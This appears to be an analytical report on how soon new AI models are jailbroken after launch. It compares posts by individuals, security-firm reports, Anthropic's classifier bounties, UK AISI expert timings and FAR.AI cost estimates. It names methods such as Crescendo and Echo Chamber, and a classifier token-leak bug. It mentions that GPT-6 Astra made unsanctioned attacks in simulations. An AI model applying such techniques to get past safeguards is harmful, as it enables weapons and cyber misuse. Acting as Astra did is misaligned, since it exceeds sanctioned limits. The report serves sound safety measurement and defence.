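It marks a change of practice. In March 2023 Albert said he had not gone to OpenAI first because the company already knew about many of these weaknesses. He also thought a jailbreak prompt was far less serious than a flaw that exposes users' private data, which he said people should report confidentially. He wanted others to build on his work, because he believed 1,000 people writing jailbreaks would find many more methods than 10 researchers in a laboratory. Pliny still published at once in August 2025, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in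 gpt-oss. Gülen thought the public post had probably hurt his chances of a prize. In December 2025, the description of Pliny's podcast episode still called his group "obsessed with radical transparency".

If the technique works as he says, withholding it can lengthen the public interval of any new model it breaks, as the delayed post did in the Heron example. Software researchers often wait 90 days before they publish, and in this case that period would end on 22 October 2026.

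Delays in publishing jailbreaks can abruptly change a whole year's figures. Suppose that people break ten models in a year, each one day after launch. If they all post at once, the median interval is one day. If the finders of four jailbreaks wait 90 days before posting, the median is still one day, because the other six intervals are unchanged. If the finders of six wait, the median jumps to 91 days, even though the models were no harder to break.

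People also keep jailbreaks private for reasons other than coordinated disclosure. Bug bounties pay for private reports, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the day of Albert's post that the company was considering one. People who want to keep using a jailbreak also have a reason not to publish it, since doing so could prompt the developer to fix it. They include anyone with a criminal purpose, so the jailbreaks that matter most for safety may be the least likely to appear on X.

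Delaying a post about a jailbreak can benefit the public because it gives the developer time to respond before thousands of people copy the prompt. But it also makes posts a less accurate measure of how soon after launch models are jailbroken, and they become less accurate as more people delay posting.

### The table by year

The only entry for 2023 is GPT-4, which old prompts jailbroke one day after launch and a new technique jailbroke after two. In 2024, GPT-4o lasted four hours, and the claims about Claude 3 have no dates. In 2025, gpt-oss lasted about a day, and Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4.5 at some point after its November launch. Every dated interval from those three years is two days or less. The intervals show no trend, but three models would be too few to reveal one.

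The 2026 cases differ from earlier ones mainly in how well they are documented. Pliny claimed jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the latter shortly after launch and over Anthropic's objection. No individual's claim turned up for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. If there was none by 7 October, Astra had gone at least 34 days without one and Opus 5.5 at least 15, both far longer than any dated interval in the table.

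Better safeguards could explain this. Based on its own tests and a testing programme with outsiders, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. Restricted access could also explain part of it. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that Astra went first to a limited group. The people who usually post jailbreaks may therefore have started late, but that accounts for a delay of days, not a month.

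The remaining explanations are that someone posted a jailbreak that is hard to find, or that someone has one and is keeping it private. The second is plausible because on 24 July, less than six weeks before Astra came out, Pliny said he was holding back a technique for all models.

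## Jailbreaks reported by security firms after launches, 2023 to 2026

The launch reports on GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 came from companies that sell security testing or protective software for AI systems. These companies usually name their method and date their reports, which makes their claims easier to check than those in a screenshot on X. But they also earn money when customers conclude that a new model is unsafe without added protection.

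### GPT-4 in one hour, two hours or a day

The earliest of these reports on GPT-4 is Adversa AI's *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack*, dated 15 March 2023. Adversa AI, which sells red-teaming software, claimed to have jailbroken the model within one hour of its release. In the same post, it said its findings came from the first few hours of testing. A month later, Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* (2023) gave the figure as two hours, which VentureBeat's *With little urging, Grok will detail how to make bombs* later repeated as fact. The company may have found the jailbreak in one hour and taken another to publish it, but it doesn't say so.

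The post's date, 15 March, doesn't show whether it went up within two hours of GPT-4's launch. OpenAI released the model on 14 March, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported the launch by 5:05 p.m. Eastern time, or 21:05 in London. A post published within two hours of the launch would be dated 15 March only if the website's clock ran about an hour or more ahead of London's. That is possible, and the post describes the release as happening "today", but the dates themselves support only an interval of one day.

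Adversa AI first tried a well-known jailbreak that had worked very well on GPT-3.5, but it failed on GPT-4. A mix of the firm's older tricks and new ones worked after a "few tries", the only count the firm gives. The outputs included phishing emails and what the firm called unethical content about gay people. The firm's post contains no reply from OpenAI.

Alex Albert also claimed the first GPT-4 jailbreak, in his interview with VentureBeat, but he posted his new technique on 16 March, a day after the date on Adversa AI's post. GPT-4 was therefore first publicly jailbroken about one day after launch, whether or not jailbreaks using old prompts count.

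### Grok-4 in two days

xAI launched Grok-4 on 9 July 2025. NeuralTrust, a company that sells software for screening AI conversations, tested the model by hand from 9 to 11 July and published its results on the last of those days. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, describes a combination of two techniques, Echo Chamber and Crescendo. Both steer a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several messages without an openly harmful request.

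According to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, Echo Chamber had been public since 23 June 2025 and Crescendo since April 2024. NeuralTrust spent the two days adapting these known attacks, and its early attempts failed because they were too direct. Since testing began on launch day, the first success may have come before 11 July, so the jailbreak took at most two days.

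The combined attack produced instructions for a Molotov cocktail in 67% of attempts, for methamphetamine in 50% and for a toxin in 30%. Pignati counted an attempt as a success if Grok-4 gave step-by-step harmful output, but he doesn't give the number of attempts. If the percentages are simple shares of attempts, there could have been as few as 3 attempts for the Molotov cocktail, 2 for methamphetamine and 10 for the toxin. Two successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The attack worked several times, but these results may not be a good guide to how often it would work for someone else.

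Neither Pignati nor SecurityWeek reports an answer from xAI.

### Three reports on GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began rolling it out that day to free users and most paying users, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Three firms then claimed to have jailbroken it within about a day.

NeuralTrust and SPLX, a company that sells automated red-teaming, published first, on 8 August. In NeuralTrust's *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, Jordà (2025) reports one success on one objective, getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail. He tested by hand and doesn't say how many attempts he made. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, the user sent three messages in the successful conversation.

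The cybersecurity company Tenable (2025) published its post on 11 August but said it had succeeded within 24 hours of the release. It also obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail with four questions, using a version of Crescendo. Tenable shows screenshots of the successful conversation but doesn't say how many others it tried.

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) describes a much larger test, with more than 1,000 attack scenarios in each of three set-ups. The set-ups differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business places ahead of its users' messages. GPT-5 scored 11 out of 100 with no system prompt, 57 with a basic one and 55 with one SPLX wrote. The firm also published an example in which the model agreed to explain how to build a bomb.

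SPLX's overall score covers more than jailbreaks, so it shouldn't be read as a jailbreak rate. It also covers made-up facts, spam and "business alignment", which includes turning down tasks outside a company's line of work and not promoting its competitors. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5* reported GPT-5's score of 11 as the model failing 89% of the time. But without a system prompt, a model has no information about the company's line of work. GPT-5 scored 1.74 on business alignment without one, and the older GPT-4o, which SPLX rates as more robust, scored zero.

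OpenAI answered the firms in general terms, and its published replies did not include a confirmation or denial of any particular jailbreak. A spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, 2025) that the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongReject, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, and was continually improving its safeguards. Tenable wrote that OpenAI was implementing fixes, but did not say which problems they addressed or when they would arrive.

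Time to patch can't be measured for GPT-5. None of the three firms gives a date for telling OpenAI about its findings, so the interval could start only at publication, and nobody reported retesting the attacks to find out when they stopped working.

### Intervals counted in hours

Press reports were imprecise about how soon after launch NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* timed the jailbreak at 24 hours, while CSO Online put it "within hours" of the launch. Jordà's post gives no time of day. GPT-5 launched on 7 August and the post is dated 8 August, so the two could be anywhere from a few minutes to almost 48 hours apart.

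A one-day error in the launch date distorts the measured time to jailbreak more. Suppose GPT-5 had launched at 10 a.m. on 7 August and somebody had jailbroken it at 6 p.m. on 8 August, 32 hours later. A reporter who dated the launch to 10 a.m. on 8 August would calculate 8 hours, a quarter of the true interval. If the jailbreak had come at 9 a.m. on 8 August, after 23 hours, the same mistake would place it one hour before the launch.

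The accuracy of a figure such as "within 24 hours" depends on the exact times of the launch and the jailbreak, and none of the firms published both. For GPT-5, the evidence supports nothing more precise than "by the next day."

### OpenAI's 5,000 hours of red-teaming

In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of pre-launch red-teaming with partners that included the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. CyberScoop quotes a larger figure from the system card, more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers and experts across all campaigns. The two figures probably differ in scope, since the 5,000 hours appear in a passage on biological risk, while the 9,000 also include tests of violent attack planning, general jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

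The firms and OpenAI's testers were mostly attacking different things, which helps explain how four questions could defeat a model after thousands of hours of testing. OpenAI's announcement links the 5,000 hours to "GPT-5 thinking", the version that reasons at length before answering, and to safeguards against biological weapons, which include classifiers that are always on. The UK institute's part in the work, which OpenAI says began in May 2025, also concerned biological misuse. NeuralTrust attacked a version called gpt-5-chat and asked about a petrol bomb. In *State of Jailbreaks*, biological requests took about 30 times as long to unblock as other harmful ones, so a model can be well defended in biology and still be jailbroken almost immediately on other topics.

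The 5,000-hour figure also measures how much testing was done, not what the testers found. They may have found that GPT-5 would describe a Molotov cocktail, and OpenAI may have decided that this was too minor to delay the launch. Or the testers may have missed it. Neither the figure nor the firms' reports show which happened.

The public can also match those hours quickly. If 10,000 users each spent half an hour trying to jailbreak GPT-5 on its first day, they would put in 5,000 hours. In this case the attackers hardly needed that many people, because the successful conversations were so short.

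The reports are still some evidence that OpenAI prepared inadequately. When GPT-5 launched, Crescendo had been public for about 16 months and Echo Chamber for more than six weeks. At least 9,000 hours of testing would have left ample time to try both attacks on everyday harmful requests. Either nobody did, or OpenAI released the model knowing that such attacks still worked for some of those requests.

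### Gemini 3 and five minutes of work

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On 1 December, Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) relayed a story from South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper about Aim Intelligence, a Seoul startup that tests AI systems. The startup said its researchers had got past the model's safeguards in five minutes.

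Those five minutes are how long the team worked, and the article gives no date for the test. The team could have started on launch day or two weeks later, so the first public jailbreak can only be dated to less than a month after launch.

According to Android Authority, Aim Intelligence said Gemini 3 Pro gave it instructions, which the team called "viable", for making the smallpox virus. The model then built a website with instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, and homemade explosives, the team said. If the instructions were correct, this would be the most serious jailbreak that any of these firms reported. But Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* notes that the team published neither its prompts nor its full results. There is no public record of an outside biologist checking the smallpox answer. Android Authority asked Google for comment but printed no reply.

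In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI, which sells no security products, asked models to argue for plainly harmful acts, including mass murder and torture. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. This makes a quick jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro more believable. It doesn't confirm the smallpox claim, because arguing for violence requires no technical knowledge and Google may guard biological requests more closely.

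### What the firms sell

Every firm in these reports sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Tenable ends its post by recommending Tenable AI Exposure, a product for controlling how employees use AI. SPLX offers a free scan, and Adversa AI invites readers to test their models on its platform. A firm that breaks a famous model on launch day gets press coverage for a day's work, but a firm that fails has nothing to advertise, so the published reports probably overstate how often such attempts succeed.

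The commercial interest also affects how firms describe their own numbers. SPLX writes that its hardened system prompt brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". But in its own results, GPT-5's overall score fell from 57 with the basic prompt to 55 with the hardened one, and its safety score fell from 57 to 52. Its security score rose from 43 to 55, and its business alignment score rose from 43 to 67. SPLX doesn't explain how it weights the categories, or why GPT-4o's security score dropped from 82 to 52 when the firm added basic safety instructions.

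NeuralTrust's Grok-4 report, last updated in October 2026, now includes a table of recommended controls with a NeuralTrust product in every row. Pignati writes that 73% of deployments or organisations have an exploitable vulnerability, but credits the figure to NeuralTrust's own data in one place and to a Gartner survey in another. The report also gives GPT-4o's launch date as March 2024, two months too early. These mistakes don't affect the Grok-4 results, since SecurityWeek reported the same dates and success rates, but they are a reason to check the report's other numbers.

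Security firms' figures can gain authority when other organisations repeat them. United Nations University presents SPLX's scores of 97 for a hardened GPT-4o and 55 for a hardened GPT-5 as findings, and suggests that better reasoning can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. Two models in one company's private test are weak evidence for that. The summary of *State of Jailbreaks* reports only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across models, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

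Developers also have a commercial interest, in their case in showing that their models are safe. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, ranked GPT-5 among the safest of OpenAI's models after its own red team tested it. SPLX's co-founder, Ante Gojsalic, told CyberScoop that Microsoft and OpenAI had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. According to SC Media, GPT-5 performed about as well as GPT-4o and o3, an earlier reasoning model, in OpenAI's own StrongReject tests. That is a more modest claim than Microsoft's, but a much better result than SPLX reported.

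### Easy targets and different thresholds

NeuralTrust and Tenable both tested GPT-5 by trying to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and NeuralTrust had done the same with Grok-4. SecurityWeek calls this a common test for proving a jailbreak. Using a standard request lets researchers compare models, and NeuralTrust took its three Grok-4 objectives from the original Crescendo paper. But Molotov cocktails are simple, and people made them long before chatbots, so instructions from an AI model add very little danger.

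This request may also be among the easiest to get a model to answer. On Grok-4, it had the highest success rate of NeuralTrust's three objectives and the toxin had the lowest, though the ranking is uncertain because the number of attempts is unknown. A firm that wants a result by the next morning has good reason to start with the request most likely to work, and its report then shows how soon the weakest safeguard failed.

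The firms also differ on what counts as breaking a model. Jordà treated one success on one request as enough, SPLX scored models out of 100 across categories that include competitor promotion, and Aim Intelligence measured time in minutes. NeuralTrust attacked both GPT-5 and Grok-4 with related methods four weeks apart, but it reported a success rate for one and a single success for the other, so these results don't show whether GPT-5 was harder to break than Grok-4.

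None of the firms demonstrated a universal jailbreak by a standard like FAR.AI's 75% threshold. NeuralTrust reported results for three requests on Grok-4 and one on GPT-5, and Tenable reported results for one request. On this evidence the jailbreaks are narrow, though they may work on more requests than the firms published tests for.

### Where the reports are stronger than posts

Despite these faults, the reports on GPT-5 give the best-supported time from launch to jailbreak so far. NeuralTrust and Tenable used related techniques to get instructions for the same weapon, in conversations of three and four messages. Tenable's result comes close to independent confirmation, which is not on record for any individual's post. It falls slightly short because Tenable published three days after NeuralTrust and knew by then that others had succeeded, although it dated its own test to the first 24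 hours after launch.

Naming a method also lets others check it later. Microsoft's researchers described Crescendo in a research paper, so anyone with access to a new model can try it and report whether it works. Researchers can also try to repeat what Tenable's screenshots and the shortened conversation in Jordà's post show, although OpenAI may have changed GPT-5 since then. The claim about Gemini 3 Pro can't be checked this way, which is unfortunate because it involves the most serious output.

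The table lists the firms' reports in the same form as the individuals' claims. Each interval runs from launch to publication, followed by the firm's own figure if it gave a shorter one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the interval ends at the date of a press report instead of the firm's own publication. The firms jailbroke new models about as fast in 2025 as in 2023, at least with easy requests. The last launch in the table is from November 2025, before the models with the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests came out, so the table doesn't show whether those models took longer to jailbreak.

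| Model | Launch | First claim | Interval | Output claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 15 March 2023, Adversa AI | 1 day (firm: 1 or 2 hours) | Phishing emails, unethical content about gay people | Sample answers |
| Grok-4 | 9 July 2025 | 11 July 2025, NeuralTrust | 2 days | Instructions for a petrol bomb, a drug and a toxin | Success rates without attempt counts |
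| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025, NeuralTrust | 1 day | Instructions for a petrol bomb | One success, shortened conversation |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025, SPLX | 1 day | Instructions for a bomb | Scores from over 1,000 scenarios per set-up, one sample answer |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 August 2025, Tenable | 4 days (firm: within 24 hours) | Instructions for a petrol bomb | Screenshots of a four-question conversation |
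| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | By 1 December 2025, Aim Intelligence | Less than a month | Instructions for smallpox virus, sarin and explosives | Press accounts, no prompts published |

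## Prize contests and expert tests that measure the effort of a jailbreak

Some tests measure how much work a jailbreak takes, which the time between a launch and the first jailbreak doesn't show. Anthropic has run contests and estimated how many hours people put in, the UK AI Security Institute times its own experts, and FAR.AI has estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. Their figures show progress that launch-day claims don't show, but they are hard to compare because the tests differ in who attacked, what access the attackers had, what they asked for and what counted as success.

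### Anthropic's first bug bounty

Before it published *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025, Anthropic spent two months paying people to attack a prototype of the system, which used classifiers to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts and answers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and estimates that 183 actively took part. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many a jailbreak got the model to answer.

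Anthropic graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. A language model listed the key points in the unrestricted answers and checked how many the contestant had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unrestricted answers. For most of the programme, contestants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

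A universal jailbreak had to get all ten questions answered, and nobody found one. Nine of the 113 reports got more than six answers. Under a stricter rule that required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report got more than five. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

Some of the nine best reports may have counted as universal under FAR.AI's looser threshold of three quarters, which would require eight answers out of ten. Each of the nine got seven, eight or nine.

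Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic chose this goal because a novice needs help with many steps of a weapons project. In its illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best contestant's results. If a project needs ten such answers and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's objection holds for skilled attackers.

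Anthropic announced that contestants spent more than 3,000 hours, which is near the low end of its estimate. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, about 26 per active contestant, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it with contestants' self-reported hours, which it warns may be too high.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. Strictness makes any system harder to jailbreak, so a count of expert-hours is of little use without the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests.

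One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. But users could exploit the same error in a public product, and that would count as a jailbreak when dating the first interval.

### The public challenge of February 2025

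From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

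Anthropic considered only one of the four winners, a team of two, to have a universal jailbreak. It judged a second borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer, and decided that the other two did not qualify. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including $10,000 for the first to clear every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It announced those two prizes only on 5 February, so the early attackers had no money to gain.

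The challenge is more like a product launch than the bounty is, because the public could attack a single target from a known date. But Anthropic points out two ways it was easier to attack than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could update a real product's classifiers in response to attacks.

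All 339 participants passed the first level, so the challenge would have produced hundreds of jailbreaks if one answer had been enough, as it is for most jailbreak posts on X. It lasted five days because participants had to get past all eight questions.

The 3,700 hours include everyone's work, successful or not, and average about 11 hours per participant. Anthropic doesn't say how long the winners took, so the total can't be compared directly with the time one successful expert needed.

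### The later bounties

A follow-up paper from Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports bounties on four more systems. Contestants again had to get eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons answered in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. In the table, a serious jailbreak got more than five answers and a universal one got all eight.

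| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage version on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the serious ones |
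| Production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for the serious one |

The rise from 27 to 100 hours is weak evidence because the 100 hours come from a single jailbreak. The number of serious jailbreaks per attempt is a better measure, though it also rests on small counts. At the first system's rate, the 226,000 attempts against the second system would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only two could easily be luck. The three later systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the first system's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment rules for the two-stage system, so better classifiers may not explain all of the difference.

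Contestants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found several, which took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find.

Contestants spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. The February 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a system would have about a 63% chance of lasting 1,736 hours without one, so the production version may be no harder to break than the version in the challenge. It is much easier to use than the first prototype, since it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 44% for the prototype.

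### The UK institute's timings

The UK AI Security Institute's 10 minutes and 7 hours come from a more tightly controlled comparison. Both times are how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. A jailbreak succeeded if the model complied at a high rate with requests it had been trained to refuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so the later one may have come from a different developer.

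A known public attack was enough for the first system, but the expert had to develop a new technique for the second, which may explain part of the fortyfold increase. The 7 hours were spent discovering the jailbreak. If the expert published it, other people could use it within minutes, until the developer fixed it.

The testers' skill probably changed as well. Xander Davies, the institute researcher who gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, said his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. If so, the rise in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. Davies also called attack time a "pretty rough metric". His talk and the institute's report use the same two timings, so they don't confirm each other.

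The improvement did not reach every model. According to Davies, a recent model from one developer took about 30 minutes to break, while one from another developer took about 5 hours. The institute made the same comparison for biological misuse, and it attributes such gaps to how much each company invests in safeguards and which systems get the best ones. Its testers found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in a defended domain. Open-weight models were about 15 times as easy to break as closed ones, according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*.

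When Davies gave his talk in December 2025, the institute had still broken every system it had tested. The time each break took is more useful for judging progress than the success rate, which is the same whether a system takes 10 minutes or 7 hours to break.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

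The 6 hours in this test and the 7 hours in the earlier one aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test covered biological misuse and this one covered cybersecurity, where legitimate security work often looks much like an attack. Showing whether safeguards got worse over time would require tests in the same domain with similar requests.

According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. They found them in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and the model seemed to remain as capable as before. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to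 uncover similar ones.

Any one fix therefore probably didn't delay the next jailbreak by much. If experts can find another universal jailbreak within hours of each repair, fixing known attacks gives limited protection against a skilled attacker, though it still helps against people who can only copy an attack. "Some within hours" doesn't specify how long the others took, so these results don't give a typical time for Sol.

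The institute's testers can have advantages that outsiders lack. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguard systems, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections and enforcement during testing. Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why an attack failed instead of guessing, and with enforcement off they don't lose their accounts after suspicious requests. If the testers had similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer.

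In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains why it worries more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each one would make the attacker's effort rise exponentially. That is true only if every block forces the attacker to start again, for example because OpenAI bans the account. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 100 exchanges would complete all 100 without a block 0.6% of the time, and would need about 170 starts on average. If the attacker could retry the blocked exchange instead, the attack would take only about 105 exchanges in total. A universal jailbreak avoids most blocks, which is why the results for GPT-5.5 and Sol are serious.

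Automation makes effort harder to measure in hours. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that the UK AISI blog says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who starts such a program and leaves it running for three days may record only one hour of work. The cost of computing time would then be a better measure of how hard the jailbreak was.

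OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests that count attempts instead of hours. Converting those results into expert-hours would require knowing how many attempts an expert makes in an hour and how much the expert learns from each one. The institute's September post on Astra covers a different problem, the unsanctioned attacks the model carried out in simulations.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

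FAR.AI measured effort in dollars in the July 2026 tests that Timm and colleagues describe. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The dollar figure is how much an attacker with the same toolkit of known techniques would spend to find a jailbreak that passes the three-quarters threshold.

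The simplest such estimate divides the cost of testing one combination of techniques by the share of combinations that are universal. If a test costs $5 and one combination in 20 is universal, an attacker needs 20 tests on average, which cost $100. FAR.AI then adjusts the result with its discount for overlapping combinations.

The method can also give a minimum for the attacker's effort when every test fails. If 1,000 independent combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations are universal. An attacker would then need at least 334 tests on average, or about $1,700 at $5 each. If another 1,000 combinations also failed, this minimum would roughly double, even though the model would be no more secure.

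FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum of this kind. Spending $14,000 might not be enough to break either model, and the two may not be equally secure. One might break after $20,000 worth of attacks, while the other might withstand $1 million worth of the same attacks.

The figures for the other two models are estimates of what a successful search would cost. The $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 is for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less than $300. FAR.AI thinks a person could collect some of the techniques from public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes.

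FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models under the same conditions, so its results are better for comparing developers than those of the other tests. It tested the models at only one point in time, so the results can't show whether models are becoming harder to break. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort but already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A skilled attacker could learn from each result and would probably pay less per jailbreak, while someone without the toolkit would have to build one first.

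Attackers' skill also helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test after failing every round of the institute's test. The institute's experts could study the safeguards and invent new attacks, while FAR.AI combined known techniques and did not adapt them to the model's replies. OpenAI had also mitigated the attacks the institute reported before launch. Sol therefore seems well protected against low-effort, known attacks but still vulnerable to experts.

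### Why launch-day claims continue

The table shows how much the main tests differ. "Weapons questions" means questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Test | Attackers and access | Requests | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | 183 active contestants, told how the system worked | Weapons questions | All 10, in half the detail | None in about 4,720 hours |
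| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | 339 members of the public, with automatic grading | Chemical weapons | All 8, with one technique | One in about 3,700 hours |
| Anthropic's bounty on the production version | Contestants | Weapons questions | All 8, in half the detail | None in about 1,736 hours |
| UK institute, two systems released in 2024–2025 | Expert red-teamer | Biological misuse | High rate of compliance | 10 minutes and over 7 hours |
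| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | Institute's experts | Malicious cyber requests | All requests that OpenAI flagged | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Low-effort attacker with a prepared toolkit | Weapons, explosives and cyber | Over three quarters of a domain | $58 for Grok 4.5, over $14,000 for Fable 5 and Sol |

The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak can rise fortyfold, to 7 hours, and people can still claim jailbreaks on launch day, partly because an expert who starts at 10 a.m. could finish by 5 p.m. A jailbreak would have to take 56 hours to occupy one expert for seven eight-hour days, and many people attack a flagship model at once.

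Most people who post jailbreaks also don't attempt anything as hard as these tests. They need only one striking answer, on any subject. For requests outside biological misuse, the institute needed 10 minutes, which is as quick as its break of the older system on biological misuse. A poster who avoids biology may therefore notice little of the improvement.

The most visible improvements are in classifiers for particular kinds of harm, and the model's own refusals don't always improve with them. When OpenAI tested the models without their monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On subjects that no classifier covers, a new model may be no harder to jailbreak than the one before it.

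Developers could extend their strictest safeguards to more subjects, but they would then refuse more legitimate requests. The institute suggests that harmful requests are easier to block when people rarely have harmless reasons to make them. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a biological weapon, but novelists, chemistry students and security engineers often ask questions like the ones in launch-day screenshots. Quick jailbreaks on these other subjects may therefore continue even if developers make biological safeguards much stronger.

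## How developers fix a jailbreak, and experiments on fast fixes

When people can jailbreak a new model within a day or two of launch, the harm depends partly on how long the jailbreak keeps working. Developers have several ways to stop a jailbreak, and the faster ones generally leave more ways to get around the fix. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the work each fix involves, not measurements.

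| Fix | Plausible time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an account or a shared chatbot | Minutes to hours | The same jailbreak from any other account |
| Block known strings | Hours | Reworded prompts |
| Change the hidden instructions | Hours to days | Prompts that override the new instructions |
| Retrain a safety classifier | Days to weeks | Techniques unlike those in the training data |
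| Train the model further | Weeks to months | New techniques |
| Replace the model | Months | Weaknesses in the new model, and old models still in service |

### From removing accounts to replacing models

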